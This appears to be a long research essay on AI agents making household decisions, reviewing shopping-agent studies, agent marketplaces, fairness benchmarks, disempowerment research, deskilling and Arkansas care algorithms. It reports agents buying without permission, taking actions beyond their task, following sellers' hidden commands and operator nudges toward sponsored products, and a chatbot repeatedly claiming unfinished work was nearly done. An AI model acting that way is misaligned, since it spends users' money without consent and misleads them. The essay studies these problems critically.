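An agent may know what someone likes without having permission to buy it. In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) asked 15 people to play shoppers with given histories and budgets. For each case, the participants marked whether an agent should not buy, should ask first or could buy automatically. Even when the product suited the shopper, was returnable and cost a normal amount, participants withheld permission for an automatic purchase in 37 of 63 answers.

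The researchers then gave the cases to 16 models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with instructions not to bother the user unless necessary. When a person had not authorised an automatic purchase, the models bought anyway between 39% and 87% of the time. Adding a short card with that person's rules cut the range to between 11% and 48%. However, the models also failed to make 36% of permitted purchases with the card, up from 15% without it.

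The models followed shoppers' spending limits much more reliably than their tastes. They almost never bought a product that cost 20% more than the shopper's stated limit, but they still bought a product 89% of the time after learning that it was a poor match for the shopper's taste. A spending cap would therefore protect the family's $2,000 but not Agnes's preference for herring.

The 15 people were role-playing, and they often disagreed. A simple statistical model trained on 30 to 40 of one person's answers predicted that person's other answers about automatic purchases fairly well, so some of the disagreement reflected stable personal differences. For the one person who judged every case, answers about clothes were little help in predicting answers about hotels. One permission setting for a whole household, or for every kind of purchase, will probably suit few household members.

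Requiring an agent to ask for approval protects people only if they refuse when they should. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants wrote their own rules for an agent and then supervised it through a simulated day. The agent carried out 148 actions that went beyond its task, and participants had personally approved 133 of them.

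### When agents buy from other agents

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, a Microsoft project, simulated a market with AI on both sides. Up to 100 customers' agents looked for restaurants or building contractors among 300 businesses, each with its own agent. They searched, asked questions, received offers and paid. The researchers scored each purchase as follows:

benefit = value × fit − price

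Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and value is twice the average price of the items. Suppose a meal usually costs $20, so its value is $40, and the customer needs parking. An agent that buys the meal for $18 at a restaurant with parking earns a benefit of $22. If the restaurant has no parking, the agent makes a loss of $18.

When the researchers gave the agents the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. Agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still when the search returned a longer list. Lengthening the list from three results to 100 reduced customers' total benefit by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

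Agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, doing so 60% to 100% of the time depending on the model and market, and they rarely took the third. With such agents, a plumber would gain more from replying a second sooner than from doing better work. Kireyev's newer results don't show whether this has changed, because his models saw all their hotels at once instead of receiving offers one after another.

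Bargaining skill may matter little when the other side controls the money. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) reports 1,049 games in which one agent held money and another asked for some. Which model held the money explained about half of the variation in how much changed hands, and which model asked explained about 2%. Without the most extreme agents, the figures were 22% and 4%. Rewriting the request made no real difference. The researchers had told the holder to keep the money, so the differences between holders may partly reflect how strictly each model follows instructions. A county might give its agent similar instructions, and then a more eloquent agent would win Agnes few extra hours of care.

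### A trial with real belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) let AI agents trade people's possessions. The company, which makes the Claude models, recruited 69 of its employees and gave each $100. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to sell and buy, and agents then haggled for them without checking back. One man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. In the market whose deals were carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to hand over the goods.

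Everyone in that market had Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic also ran three research versions in which no goods changed hands. In two of them, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. Across all the markets, Opus agents earned $2.68 more than Haiku agents when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for $38.

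Those gaps are large when the median price is $12. Someone who made three sales and three purchases through Haiku would be about $15 worse off. Instructions to bargain hard had no clear effect, so people couldn't use them to make up for a weak agent.

Participants don't seem to have noticed a difference between the models. They rated the fairness of individual deals at 4.05 when Opus represented them and 4.06 when Haiku did, on a scale where 4 is fair to both sides. Of 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time.

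The average fairness rating may hide deals that people considered unfair, because the scale runs from unfair to one party to unfair to the other. If the two ends stood for buyer and seller, a Haiku user who overpaid for one item and sold another for too little would have given ratings that cancelled out. The ranking of results doesn't have this problem, and it also gives little sign that people knew they had done worse. Nobody lost real money because of a weaker agent, and colleagues selling each other things they no longer want are friendlier than people in most markets. But people who see only their own deals have nothing to compare them with, and this would also be true on a public marketplace.

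### How sellers can influence the choice

The mock shop's agents penalized products labeled "Sponsored", but sellers can influence agents in less obvious ways. When Allouah and colleagues had an AI rewrite one product's description without inventing features, the product's share of sales rose by about 3 to 6 percentage points on average. Most rewrites had no measurable effect, but a few raised the share by more than 20 points. In the Microsoft market, some businesses used fake awards, invented reviews or hidden commands. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost entirely resisted these tactics, but GPT-4o and two small open models often paid the businesses that used them.

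The company running the assistant has even more influence than the seller. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier test in which the operator nudged 23 leading models towards a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative, and most of them recommended it. Users can reduce this effect with a short prompt. The most effective of four prompts cut such recommendations by a factor of 47 on average in ten open models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. But users with a standing weekly order aren't there to type the prompt when the assistant makes the purchase.

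It is less clear how much this influence harms people. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) studied shoppers choosing eBooks with an AI assistant. As *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) summarises the results, the study had 2,012 participants, and many more of them selected randomly chosen books when an assistant actively promoted them than when the books were placed prominently in search results. Yet when participants could keep their book or take $1 instead, their choices showed no significant evidence that they valued the promoted books less. Perhaps they would have liked many books equally, or perhaps a choice between a book and a dollar is too crude to detect a small loss.

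### Dividing goods among several people

A family's agent also decides who gets what. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) compared how models divide goods with people's preferences, using three standards. A division is *equitable* if everyone values their own share equally. It is *envy-free* if nobody would rather have someone else's share, as in Dworkin's envy test. The *maximin* rule, associated with the philosopher John Rawls, makes the worst-off person as well off as possible.

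In an invented case, an agent has a radio, a bicycle and $60 to divide between Agnes and Theo. Agnes values the radio at $30 and has no use for the bicycle. Theo values the bicycle at $90 and the radio at $10. Agnes should clearly get the radio and Theo the bicycle, but the cash can go either way:

| Division of the cash | Agnes's total | Theo's total | Envy-free? | Equitable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
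| $30 each | $60 | $120 | Yes | No |
| All to Agnes | $90 | $90 | Yes | Yes |

Both divisions create $180 of value. Giving Agnes all the cash removes the inequality without wasting anything, and it also follows the maximin rule.

Hosseini and Khanna found that the models failed to use money this way, and that their divisions generally didn't match what people prefer. Some models behaved very differently when they chose from a menu of divisions instead of composing their own. This suggests a safeguard in which an agent shows the family three or four ways to split the $200 pot, including an equal one, and lets them pick. But whoever writes the menu would then have the agenda control that Boudreaux worries about.

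If a model's answer depends on how the question is worded, the model is unlikely to have one fixed standard of fairness that a family could look up before buying. It is also unclear whose preferences the model should match. Most people might favour an equal split, but Agnes and Theo could reasonably agree on something else.

### Scoring support for human agency

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, tested something closer to paternalism. They define human agency as a person's capacity to shape their future deliberately through their own actions, and measure six kinds of behaviour that they think support it:

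| Behaviour | What earns a high score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asking for crucial missing information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Respecting an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, even at a cost in money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Pointing out a false statement without being asked | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaving a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
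| Encourage learning | Guiding a student without giving the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declining to become the user's partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |

GPT-4.1 wrote the 500 test messages for each behaviour. Another model, o3, graded each reply by deducting points from ten. In the learning test, for example, it deducted seven points for giving away the answer and four for failing to ask guiding questions. When 468 people graded a sample of replies, o3's grades matched their average moderately well, and better than individual people's grades did.

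The averages cover 25 models. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding value manipulation, at 25%, compared with 56% for Meta's. Newer models didn't always score higher. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 93.5% on social boundaries, and the later Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7%. The newest models in the published results are GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude 4.1 Opus, all from 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about the agents that families can use now.

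The value manipulation test matters most for Agnes. In this test, a user states an odd preference and must choose between following it and gaining something most people want. An assistant loses points if it steers the user towards the conventional benefit, as the family's agent might steer Agnes towards cod.

Critics could object that other parts of the benchmark impose a particular view of good help. In the test of important decisions, the user explicitly asks the assistant to decide and gives a reason, such as stress. An assistant scores well if it refuses for the user's own good, although Sunstein would call forcing the user to choose paternalistic.

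Sturgeon and colleagues accept that definitions of agency are contested and that some users will prefer an assistant with lower scores. They call the benchmark a diagnostic tool and warn developers not to treat its scores as targets. That is a good answer as long as developers heed the warning. Differing preferences are also a reason not to add up the six scores, because a household may want different behaviour for different people. Carmen might want an assistant to make Theo work out his own homework but give her a direct answer when she asks which heat pump to buy.

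### Three explanations for the same fish

Agnes's basket alone can't reveal whether the agent replaced her herring with cod under a health rule she never agreed to, which would be paternalism, or because a seller paid the operator to promote cod. The agent may also have made an error, taking the first fish on the page. An experiment could distinguish the three explanations by changing one thing at a time:

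| Change | If it was a position error | If the operator was promoting cod | If it was a health rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the list of fish | Choice often changes | Still cod | Still cod |
| Remove the operator's instruction to promote cod | Still cod | Choice may change | Still cod |
| Remove her blood pressure from the notes | Still cod | Still cod | Choice may change |

The explanations can overlap. If a shop sells the top position on its page to the cod supplier, the supplier profits from the agent's error without instructing the agent. Each explanation calls for a different remedy. Better software can correct an error, disclosure rules or a ban can address the payment, and only Agnes's consent can settle the health rule.

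The shopping tests mostly make changes like the first two. None removes a medical note to see whether the basket changes, though that experiment would be easy to run. The provider would have to run it or let an auditor do so, because a family can't see the operator's instructions or reorder the shop's page.

### When millions of baskets share a bias

When a million families shop for themselves, many of their mistakes cancel out, because one family overrates a brand that another ignores. If the same model shops for all of them, its mistakes don't cancel out, because it repeats them for every family. If it overpaid by 5% on $20 of groceries a week, each family would lose $1 a week, which hardly anyone would notice, but together they would lose $52 million a year. Many sellers would also spend a great deal to influence a million copies of an agent, though none would spend much to influence one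 family's agent alone.

Sales could also become more concentrated. In the mock shop, some stapler brands sold nothing. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) compared agents with people in the same market game and found that agents generally traded more but with far fewer sellers.

A software update can redirect all this demand at once. When the official version of Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced a preview version, the model switched from favoring products in the bottom row of the page to favoring those in the top row, and sales moved between products even though the shop had changed nothing. A small supplier could therefore lose thousands of customers overnight even if none of them had decided to leave.

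Variety among models limits the danger, because some of their biases would offset one another if families used many different models. Kireyev found that two models from the same company were no more alike in the hotel brands they favored than two from different companies. Lock-in weakens this protection, since families who find it hard to leave the most popular agent will remain subject to its bias even if they know about it.

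Using a variety of models doesn't help with biases that most of them share. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) cites a test in which agents running on Claude, GPT-4.1 and Gemini made 77% of their choices from the top half of the page. Providers could reduce this bias by having the agent choose several times from differently shuffled lists and taking the most common answer. All three models in the mock shop also favored products with the "Overall Pick" label. The shop itself awards that label, and shuffling the list would not reduce its influence.

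## Records and surveys of people who hand decisions to AI

Controlled tests show how an agent picks a hotel or a fish, but the shoppers in them are usually invented. To learn which decisions real people hand to AI, and what happens to those people afterwards, researchers have to study usage records or survey users.

### A week of conversations with Claude

For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain, Douglas and Duvenaud examined 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, during one week of December 2025. Two of the four worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped to write *Gradual Disempowerment*. They looked for signs of *situational disempowerment*. A person is situationally disempowered to the extent that

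1. they hold inaccurate beliefs about reality,
2. they make value judgments that aren't true to their own values, or
3. they act, or someone acts for them, in ways that don't fit those values.

The researchers name three ways in which a chatbot can contribute to this: reality distortion, value judgment distortion and action distortion. Suppose Joel complains to a chatbot that his sister never visits Agnes. If it assures him that she only cares about the inheritance, which it can't know, it may distort his view of reality. If it tells him that a decent son would cut her off, and he accepts this although family loyalty matters a great deal to him, it distorts his value judgment. If it writes the message that cuts her off, and he sends it without really meaning it, it distorts his action. Action distortion is closest to what an allocating system could do, because its definition includes actions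 that someone else takes for the person.

Situational disempowerment, by design, doesn't measure how much power people have. If Agnes understands her position and acts on her own values, she isn't disempowered in this sense, even if she needs four hours of care a day and gets two.

To protect privacy, the researchers had AI models do the reading. One model screened out conversations where the question hardly arose, such as most coding help, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human grader's. That is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale, since a moderate case that the model calls mild counts as agreement. Anthropic gives these approximate rates for conversations with the potential for each kind of distortion:

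| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. Action distortion is the rarest kind of distortion at the severe level, which for this kind means that people hand over many decisions across their lives, but it is the most common at the moderate level, which means that they regularly hand over some significant ones.

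The rate varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion (Anthropic's own chart shows closer to 9.5%), compared with about 5% for health and wellness, about 1.2% for business and finance, and below 1% for software development. The low figure for business and finance is mildly reassuring about household budgets. But an argument over whether Agnes should pay for her own taxis is about both money and family, and people seem most inclined to ask for a verdict on the family side.

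The typical user in these conversations asked to be told what to do or what to write, and accepted the answer with little resistance. The most common form of action distortion was a complete script, often for a message to a partner or relative. Some of the most dependent users asked whether to shower or eat first.

### Approval, regret and a rising trend

Claude's users can rate a conversation with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion got a thumbs up more often than average. Ratings fell below average when a user seemed to have made a value judgment or taken an action that wasn't really their own, partly because the researchers used expressions of regret to identify these cases. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave favourable ratings.

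These ratings matter because companies use people's preferences to train their models. A *preference model* learns to predict which of several replies people would prefer, and training then pushes the chatbot towards such replies. The researchers tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 invented prompts designed to draw a chatbot into taking over someone's judgment. Using the model to select from up to 32 replies didn't much change how common disempowering replies were. So it didn't push the chatbot towards taking over, as raw user ratings might have, but it offered little protection either.

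The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. Two new Claude models came out around then, but the increase took months, and the researchers don't attribute it to any single cause. People talked more about risky topics such as relationships, but the share also rose within those topics. Users may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot, or different people may have started to leave ratings.

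Better software alone could have produced the increase. Suppose 1,000 ratings include 50 troubling conversations and 500 complaints about plain mistakes. If a new model halves the complaints, the total falls to 750 ratings and the troubling share rises from 5% to 6.7%, although there are still 50 troubling conversations.

### What one conversation can't show

All these rates are for *potential* disempowerment, because researchers can't tell from a transcript what a person truly values. Joel's message to his sister may be what he has wanted to tell her for years. The researchers compare the chatbot to a doctor. She has the potential to disempower a patient because she controls his prescriptions and much of what he knows about his illness, even if she always acts in his interest.

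Clear signs of actual harm were much rarer. There were clear signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (about 720 of the 1.5 million) and of distorted actions in 0.018% (about 270). The researchers found no clear case of distorted value judgments. All three counts are probably too low, since few people return to a chatbot to tell it they regret taking its advice.

The researchers also couldn't follow a person from one conversation to the next, which seriously limits what the records can show about dependence. Suppose Carmen asks a chatbot to plan dinner every day for two years. The grading scheme scores low-stakes help as "none", so her 730 requests would show no problem even if she could no longer plan a week of meals. The scheme has a separate rating for reliance, which was severe in about 1 in 2,500 conversations. But the grader can only notice reliance that shows in the conversation,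 and most people have no reason to tell a chatbot how they would cope without it.

Even if Carmen did lose the skill, the researchers wouldn't necessarily call her disempowered. They think losing a skill is disempowering only if people need it to see the world accurately, to know what matters to them or to act on it. For example, sailors who navigate by GPS no longer need to steer by the stars, and the researchers don't think this has made them less empowered. By this standard, Carmen would be disempowered if she forgot how to tell whether Agnes is unhappy, but probably not if she forgot how to compare electricity tariffs.

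This is a sensible answer to anyone who thinks every lost skill is a loss of freedom, but the sailor still depends on GPS. He has a problem if it fails, and a supplier who knows he depends on it can charge him more. Which skills are essential, rather than just useful, also tends to change. Being able to compare tariffs matters little while the agent is honest, but much more once it starts to favour a supplier that pays commission.

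### People who feel more in control

The people who delegate most to AI tend to describe this as a way of gaining control. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is an ethnography of 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore, conducted between April and July 2025. Google funded the work and employed several of the researchers. The main participants, who all used a chatbot daily, recorded short video diaries and then talked to a researcher for about two hours at home or at work. In some cases a friend or relative joined a further interview, which helped the researchers check what the user had told them.

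Participants most commonly felt more able to shape their own lives. They felt better able to get things done, think clearly, handle their emotions and deal with other people, and a smaller number felt better able to deal with institutions. Koh, a parent in Singapore (all the names are pseudonyms), had known nothing about support for an autistic son but could now judge whether clinicians were worth their fees. Joel might similarly have a chatbot do the reading for an appeal against a cut in his mother's care hours, so that he has more say in the result.

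Mistakes rarely put these people off. Rhonda, an American business owner, asked a chatbot for a presentation to investors, and it told her several times that the work was nearly finished. Ten hours before the meeting it failed, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it, partly because she credited it with helping her leave a religious cult. Her case is evidence against the idea that customers will quickly abandon a poor agent. If people judge an assistant by how capable it makes them feel, a provider can make many mistakes with their groceries before they leave.

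People whose lives were least stable reported the largest gains. Angela, who had several jobs and had recently lost a parent, used a chatbot as her nutritionist, adviser and "big sister". She believed it had helped her reverse her prediabetes, leave her partner and get an abusive manager fired. Nathan, a teacher with plenty of friends, used his for paperwork and didn't feel that it had transformed his life. People who doubted their own judgment could get stuck. Lila, for example, kept having a chatbot revise the same email, then blamed herself for wasting time.

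Angela's conversations might well have counted as troubling in *Who's in Charge?*, where verdicts on romantic partners were a recurring pattern. She describes what happened as a rescue, but a grader could reasonably mark it as her handing over a major decision. Both may be right, since she may have left a bad relationship because a machine told her to and be glad of it ten years later. Nobody can settle this from a transcript or one interview, and the best evidence would come from asking her again after several years.

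Beacock and colleagues call the gains *perceived* and warn that some may be illusory or may reduce what people can do later. Their participants had the same worry. One of them, Travis, caught himself about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum and told himself he was "getting dumb". The sample also favours positive reports, because it consisted of daily users and so left out anyone who had tried a chatbot and given up. Participants were also mostly asking for advice, and someone who feels more capable after talking through a budget may feel differently about an agent that has already spent the money.

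### Do people lose the skills they hand over?

Experiments can test Travis's worry. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports one with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. Some classes practised mathematics with only their books and notes, some also had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and some had a tutoring version that gave teacher-designed hints and avoided giving away answers. During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those with only books, and pupils with the tutoring version scored 127% higher. All the pupils then took an exam without AI. Those who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than the books-only group, while those who had used the tutoring version scored about the same as that group.

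The pupils who had learned less didn't realise it. The tutoring version had a good result, and it behaved in a way that scores well on HumanAgencyBench. This suggests that the design of the help matters more than whether people have help at all. But the pupils who learned less failed to acquire a skill, which is different from losing one.

The best-known evidence of experts losing skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths that could turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to point out such growths. In examinations without the software, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before it was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after.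 If the software caused the drop, then within a few months it had weakened a skill that these doctors had practised on thousands of patients.

The software may not have caused the drop. The study compared two periods and had no control group of doctors who never got the software. The centres also did many more colonoscopies in the second period, so doctors may have missed more growths because they were tired or hurried.

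A third kind of evidence concerns whether people check an answer at all. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave gave people puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong and let them consult an AI that the researchers had secretly made right or wrong. In the first of three experiments, people with access to the AI were 25 percentage points more accurate than people working alone when the AI was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Access to the AI also made people more confident, even after it had misled them. Shaw and Nave call accepting the AI's answer without checking it *cognitive surrender*. This differs from a loss of skill, because the same people might have solved the puzzles had they tried, but the result for a family is much the same if nobody tries.

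Navigation is the nearest everyday case. It is more like running a household than a mathematics exam is, because adults practise it without thinking of it as a skill. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) found that drivers who had relied more on GPS were worse at finding their way without it. When the researchers retested 13 of the 50 drivers three years later, the heavier users' ability had declined more. The retested group was very small, and the drivers chose for themselves how much to use GPS.

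Direct evidence about budgeting, cooking or family planning seems to be lacking. No one appears to have published an experiment in which families had an AI agent run the house for a year and then had to manage without it. Until someone does, conclusions about these tasks have to rest on how closely each one resembles the tasks researchers have studied.

Cooking is probably the safest. When an agent plans meals and orders food, somebody still has to cook, so the practice continues, and a bad dinner is obvious the same evening. But the cook may stop noticing when food such as spinach needs to be eaten.

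Budgeting looks more exposed because mistakes can take months to show, and people can accept a plausible total on a screen as uncritically as a plausible answer to a puzzle. Carmen might approve $1,100 for groceries every month without noticing that the family now throws away a tenth of the food.

When a family hands its planning to an AI, it mostly loses track of information, such as which morning the care worker comes late. Carmen and Joel could relearn that in a minute from a list on the fridge. Depending on an AI for such information can be just as dangerous during an outage as losing a skill that takes years to rebuild, but it is much easier to fix.

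The school experiment applies best to Theo, who has never run a household. If the agent does all the planning until he leaves home, he may end up like the pupils who had the ordinary chatbot, and like them believe he has learned as much as anyone. The experiment suggests that the agent could instead ask him to plan Tuesday's dinner within $20, point out that he has forgotten Agnes's soft food, and leave him to fix it. McCord's claim that judgment withers is still close to a guess for an adult who has stopped choosing detergent.

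### One agent, several people

Almost all of this research follows one person using one assistant, but a household has several people who want different things and may share one account.

Wen, Liu and Yao (2025), in *Families' Vision of Generative AI Agents for Household Safety*, asked 13 pairs of American parents and teenagers aged 13 to 15 what they would want from AI agents at home. They interviewed each person alone, then brought the pairs together a week later for a two-hour session. The families imagined a household manager, a private tutor and a family therapist. They preferred these three helpers to a single agent for safety, and wanted firm limits on what information each could share with the others.

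The household manager comes closest to an allocating system. One father and daughter wanted it to make chore lists and track who had done what, so they would stop arguing about whose turn it was. A boy who couldn't get up in the morning thought an agent might nag him more patiently than his mother did. In such cases the agent appeals to people because it isn't a parent. A record that neither side wrote could well end some arguments, provided both accept what it includes. A record that includes loading the dishwasher but not sitting with a grandmother will be unfair to whoever sits with her.

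Some families also wanted the agent to help parents supervise their children. One wanted it to alert the mother if her child used her shopping account to buy beer, and another wanted it to manage screen time. Some teenagers liked the idea of an AI they could tell things they wouldn't tell a parent, while one 13-year-old dismissed a "talking buddy" as stupid. In general, young people were more open to the agents and parents worried more about privacy, but children still wanted a say in how information about their safety reached their parents.

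Wen and colleagues propose that the agents keep separate memories, ask for consent during conversation and share information selectively. These are good protections for a teenager's secrets, but they don't settle whose wishes the agent should follow when Theo wants to stay out and Carmen has told it to expect him at seven.

The families had never used the software they described and had only heard from the researchers what it might do. The teenagers gave many of their answers with a parent in the room. Ten of the 13 parents were mothers, and no one represented a grandparent in Agnes's position.

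For *Who's In Control?* (2019), Geeng and Roesner interviewed 18 people who lived with others in homes with smart devices, and questioned them again as they used the devices. They found that the person who installed the devices had an outsized role in choosing, controlling and repairing them. Most participants had installed the devices themselves, which may be why the researchers heard few complaints from other household members. A later study, *"We Just Use What They Give Us"* (2021), examined "passenger users", who live with a system that someone else has set up.

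Usually this is a division of labour that nobody minds, but it can also enable abuse. In 2018 Nellie Bowles reported in the *New York Times* on abusers who used phone apps to control the thermostats, locks and lights in a partner's or former partner's home. Her report relies on accounts from victims and the people who help them, so it can't show how common the abuse is, but it does show that the person who installed the devices can keep control of them after the relationship ends.

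An agent could add to this advantage without anybody intending it. Suppose the family's agent learns from corrections and gives each one equal weight. In a month Carmen makes 40, Joel makes 15, Agnes makes one and Theo, who has no account, makes none. Carmen then supplies 71% of what the agent learns about the family's wishes, Joel 27% and Agnes 2%. If Carmen likes to eat at eight and Agnes would rather eat at six, the agent will learn that the family eats at eight. It will then order food that suits a late dinner and schedule Agnes's evening medicine around it.

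The agent also reports mainly to the people who set it up. Carmen gets the requests for approval, so she sees most of the decisions before they take effect, while Agnes finds out afterward. If the provider asks for a rating, Carmen gives it, so an agent that served her perfectly could get top ratings every month while slowly rearranging everyone else's day.

A late dinner that suits Carmen isn't paternalism, because nobody chose it for Agnes's good, but Agnes may resent it just as much. The first step is to give Agnes a way to speak to the agent without Carmen's phone. Giving each person's wishes a fixed weight, however often they speak, would also help, but it would annoy Carmen, who does most of the work.

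Press accounts of time saved may leave out work that the agent shifted to someone else in the household. The story of the mother of three who used Muse as a house manager is an anecdote, like most such stories, and it is told by the person who set the agent up. If an agent saves Carmen three hours a week by giving Theo two more hours of chores, she can truthfully report saving three hours, although the household as a whole has saved only one.

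### How experts rate the loss of agency

Some researchers have asked experts to estimate risks that nobody can yet measure. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a *Delphi study*, in which experts anonymously give ratings and reasons, see the others' responses, and may then revise their own. In late 2025, 272 experts considered 24 risks over three rounds, and for most questions rated only the risks they claimed to know about. One risk, "loss of human agency and autonomy", covers people who delegate key decisions to AI as well as AI decisions that reduce people's control over their lives. 127 of the experts claimed expertise in it.

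Loss of agency was not among the five risks with the highest expected severity over the next five years, which included dangerous AI capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and the concentration of power. The lowest of those five averaged 3.44 on a scale from 1 to 5, so loss of agency scored no higher than that. It was also not among the five risks that experts most often named in their top three concerns. Even so, the experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of a catastrophe by 2030, assuming that governments and companies take sensible, affordable precautions. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or comparable damage to something like democracy.

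The severity scale probably understates a risk of this kind. It covers ten types of harm, including death, financial loss, discrimination and damage to privacy and democracy, but not the gradual loss of people's say in how they live. If a million households no longer chose their own meals, the harm would rate low on the scale unless they also lost money or rights. The closely related risk of relying too much on AI ranked 20th for severity but eighth among the experts' top concerns, and Saeri and colleagues suggest that the scale may have missed part of what worried people.

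The experts' comments had little in common. One picked loss of agency as a top concern because they expected it to be neglected while there was still time to act. Another put the chance of it causing a catastrophe at 10% without new precautions and 5% with them, and held users mainly responsible because they decide what to delegate. A third blamed developers because their designs determine how much is left for users to decide. For most of the 24 risks, the panel leaned towards the third view, giving developers and governments more responsibility than users. That seems right in Agnes's case, because she delegated nothing.

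Ratings like these help in deciding what to study, because they show what informed people believe and where they disagree, but they are poor evidence of how often something happens. The experts were specialists in AI risk with no proven record of forecasting, some had volunteered, and most of those who gave a location were in Europe or North America. People who have chosen to study the loss of agency are also likely to think it important. A ranking among 24 global dangers, whether low or high, doesn't show how serious the problem is for a family or how common it is.

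Companies seldom mention the risk in public. For *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched the published documents of the world's 100 largest listed companies and found that four acknowledged it, while 41 acknowledged discrimination by AI. All four were in the information sector, which includes software and telecommunications. None of the banks, shops or insurers in the sample acknowledged it, though they are likely to run many of the systems that decide what a household gets. OpenAI and Anthropic weren't in the sample because neither was a listed company, and a company can deal with a risk without writing about it.

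## Case reports from care, welfare and food distribution

Banks and insurers seldom have to reveal how their systems decide what a household gets, but public agencies sometimes do because the people they serve can sue. Lawsuits over home care in Arkansas and Idaho have put formulas, data and officials' sworn testimony on the public record. These records show in detail how two systems failed and how long the repairs took. They can't show how often such systems fail, because lawsuits are a biased sample: people don't sue when an algorithm gives them more help.

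### How Arkansas took the decision away from its nurses

Arkansas pays carers to help elderly and disabled people on low incomes wash, eat and get out of bed at home. The money comes through Medicaid, a health insurance programme that the federal government and the states fund together. According to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a leaflet for people in the programme, the method of setting weekly hours changed twice:

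1. Until 2013, a state nurse visited, asked about 30 questions and decided the hours.
2. From 2013, the nurse asked more than 280 questions, but still decided.
3. From January 2016, the nurse asked the questions and an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups, or RUGs, sorted the person into one of 23 groups. Each group had a fixed number of hours.

According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*, the federal government had approved the programme on the understanding that the state would adopt an "objective tool". There is a fair case for one, because two nurses may give different hours of care to people with the same needs. But under RUGs, nurses could no longer add an hour for something the questions had missed, such as a steep staircase.

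A May 2016 review by the Arkansas Department of Human Services found that 47% of recipients, about 4,000 people, had lost hours of care. Recipients who later sued alleged an average loss of 43%, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). At that rate, someone with 40 hours of care a week would be left with about 23.

Nobody knows how typical that loss was. About 100 people went to Legal Aid, roughly one in forty of those who had lost hours, and most of them had been receiving at least 40 hours a week. Legal Aid inferred that the most disabled people had lost the most, which is plausible, but people with large losses are also the most likely to look for a lawyer. *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, from the University of Michigan Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation, includes an extract from a 2018 news report in which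 state officials said that many people's hours had gone up. The department told a court that it didn't regularly keep statistics on the cuts, so neither side could prove its claim.

The harm to some individuals is much clearer. In a 2021 news report in the AI Incident Database, Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer who led the case, described clients who skipped meals or got bed sores because nobody was there to turn them. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and can't use her hands, was left without help to use the toilet.

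The lawsuits also uncovered plain errors. The Markup's *Can a Robot Decide My Medical Treatment?* (2020) reports that the software vendor hadn't properly accounted for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which lowered the hours of hundreds of people. AI Now Institute's *Litigating Algorithms* (2018) reports that the underlying framework didn't identify the two conditions and that the software implementing it also contained coding errors. Checking the software against the framework would have caught only the coding errors.

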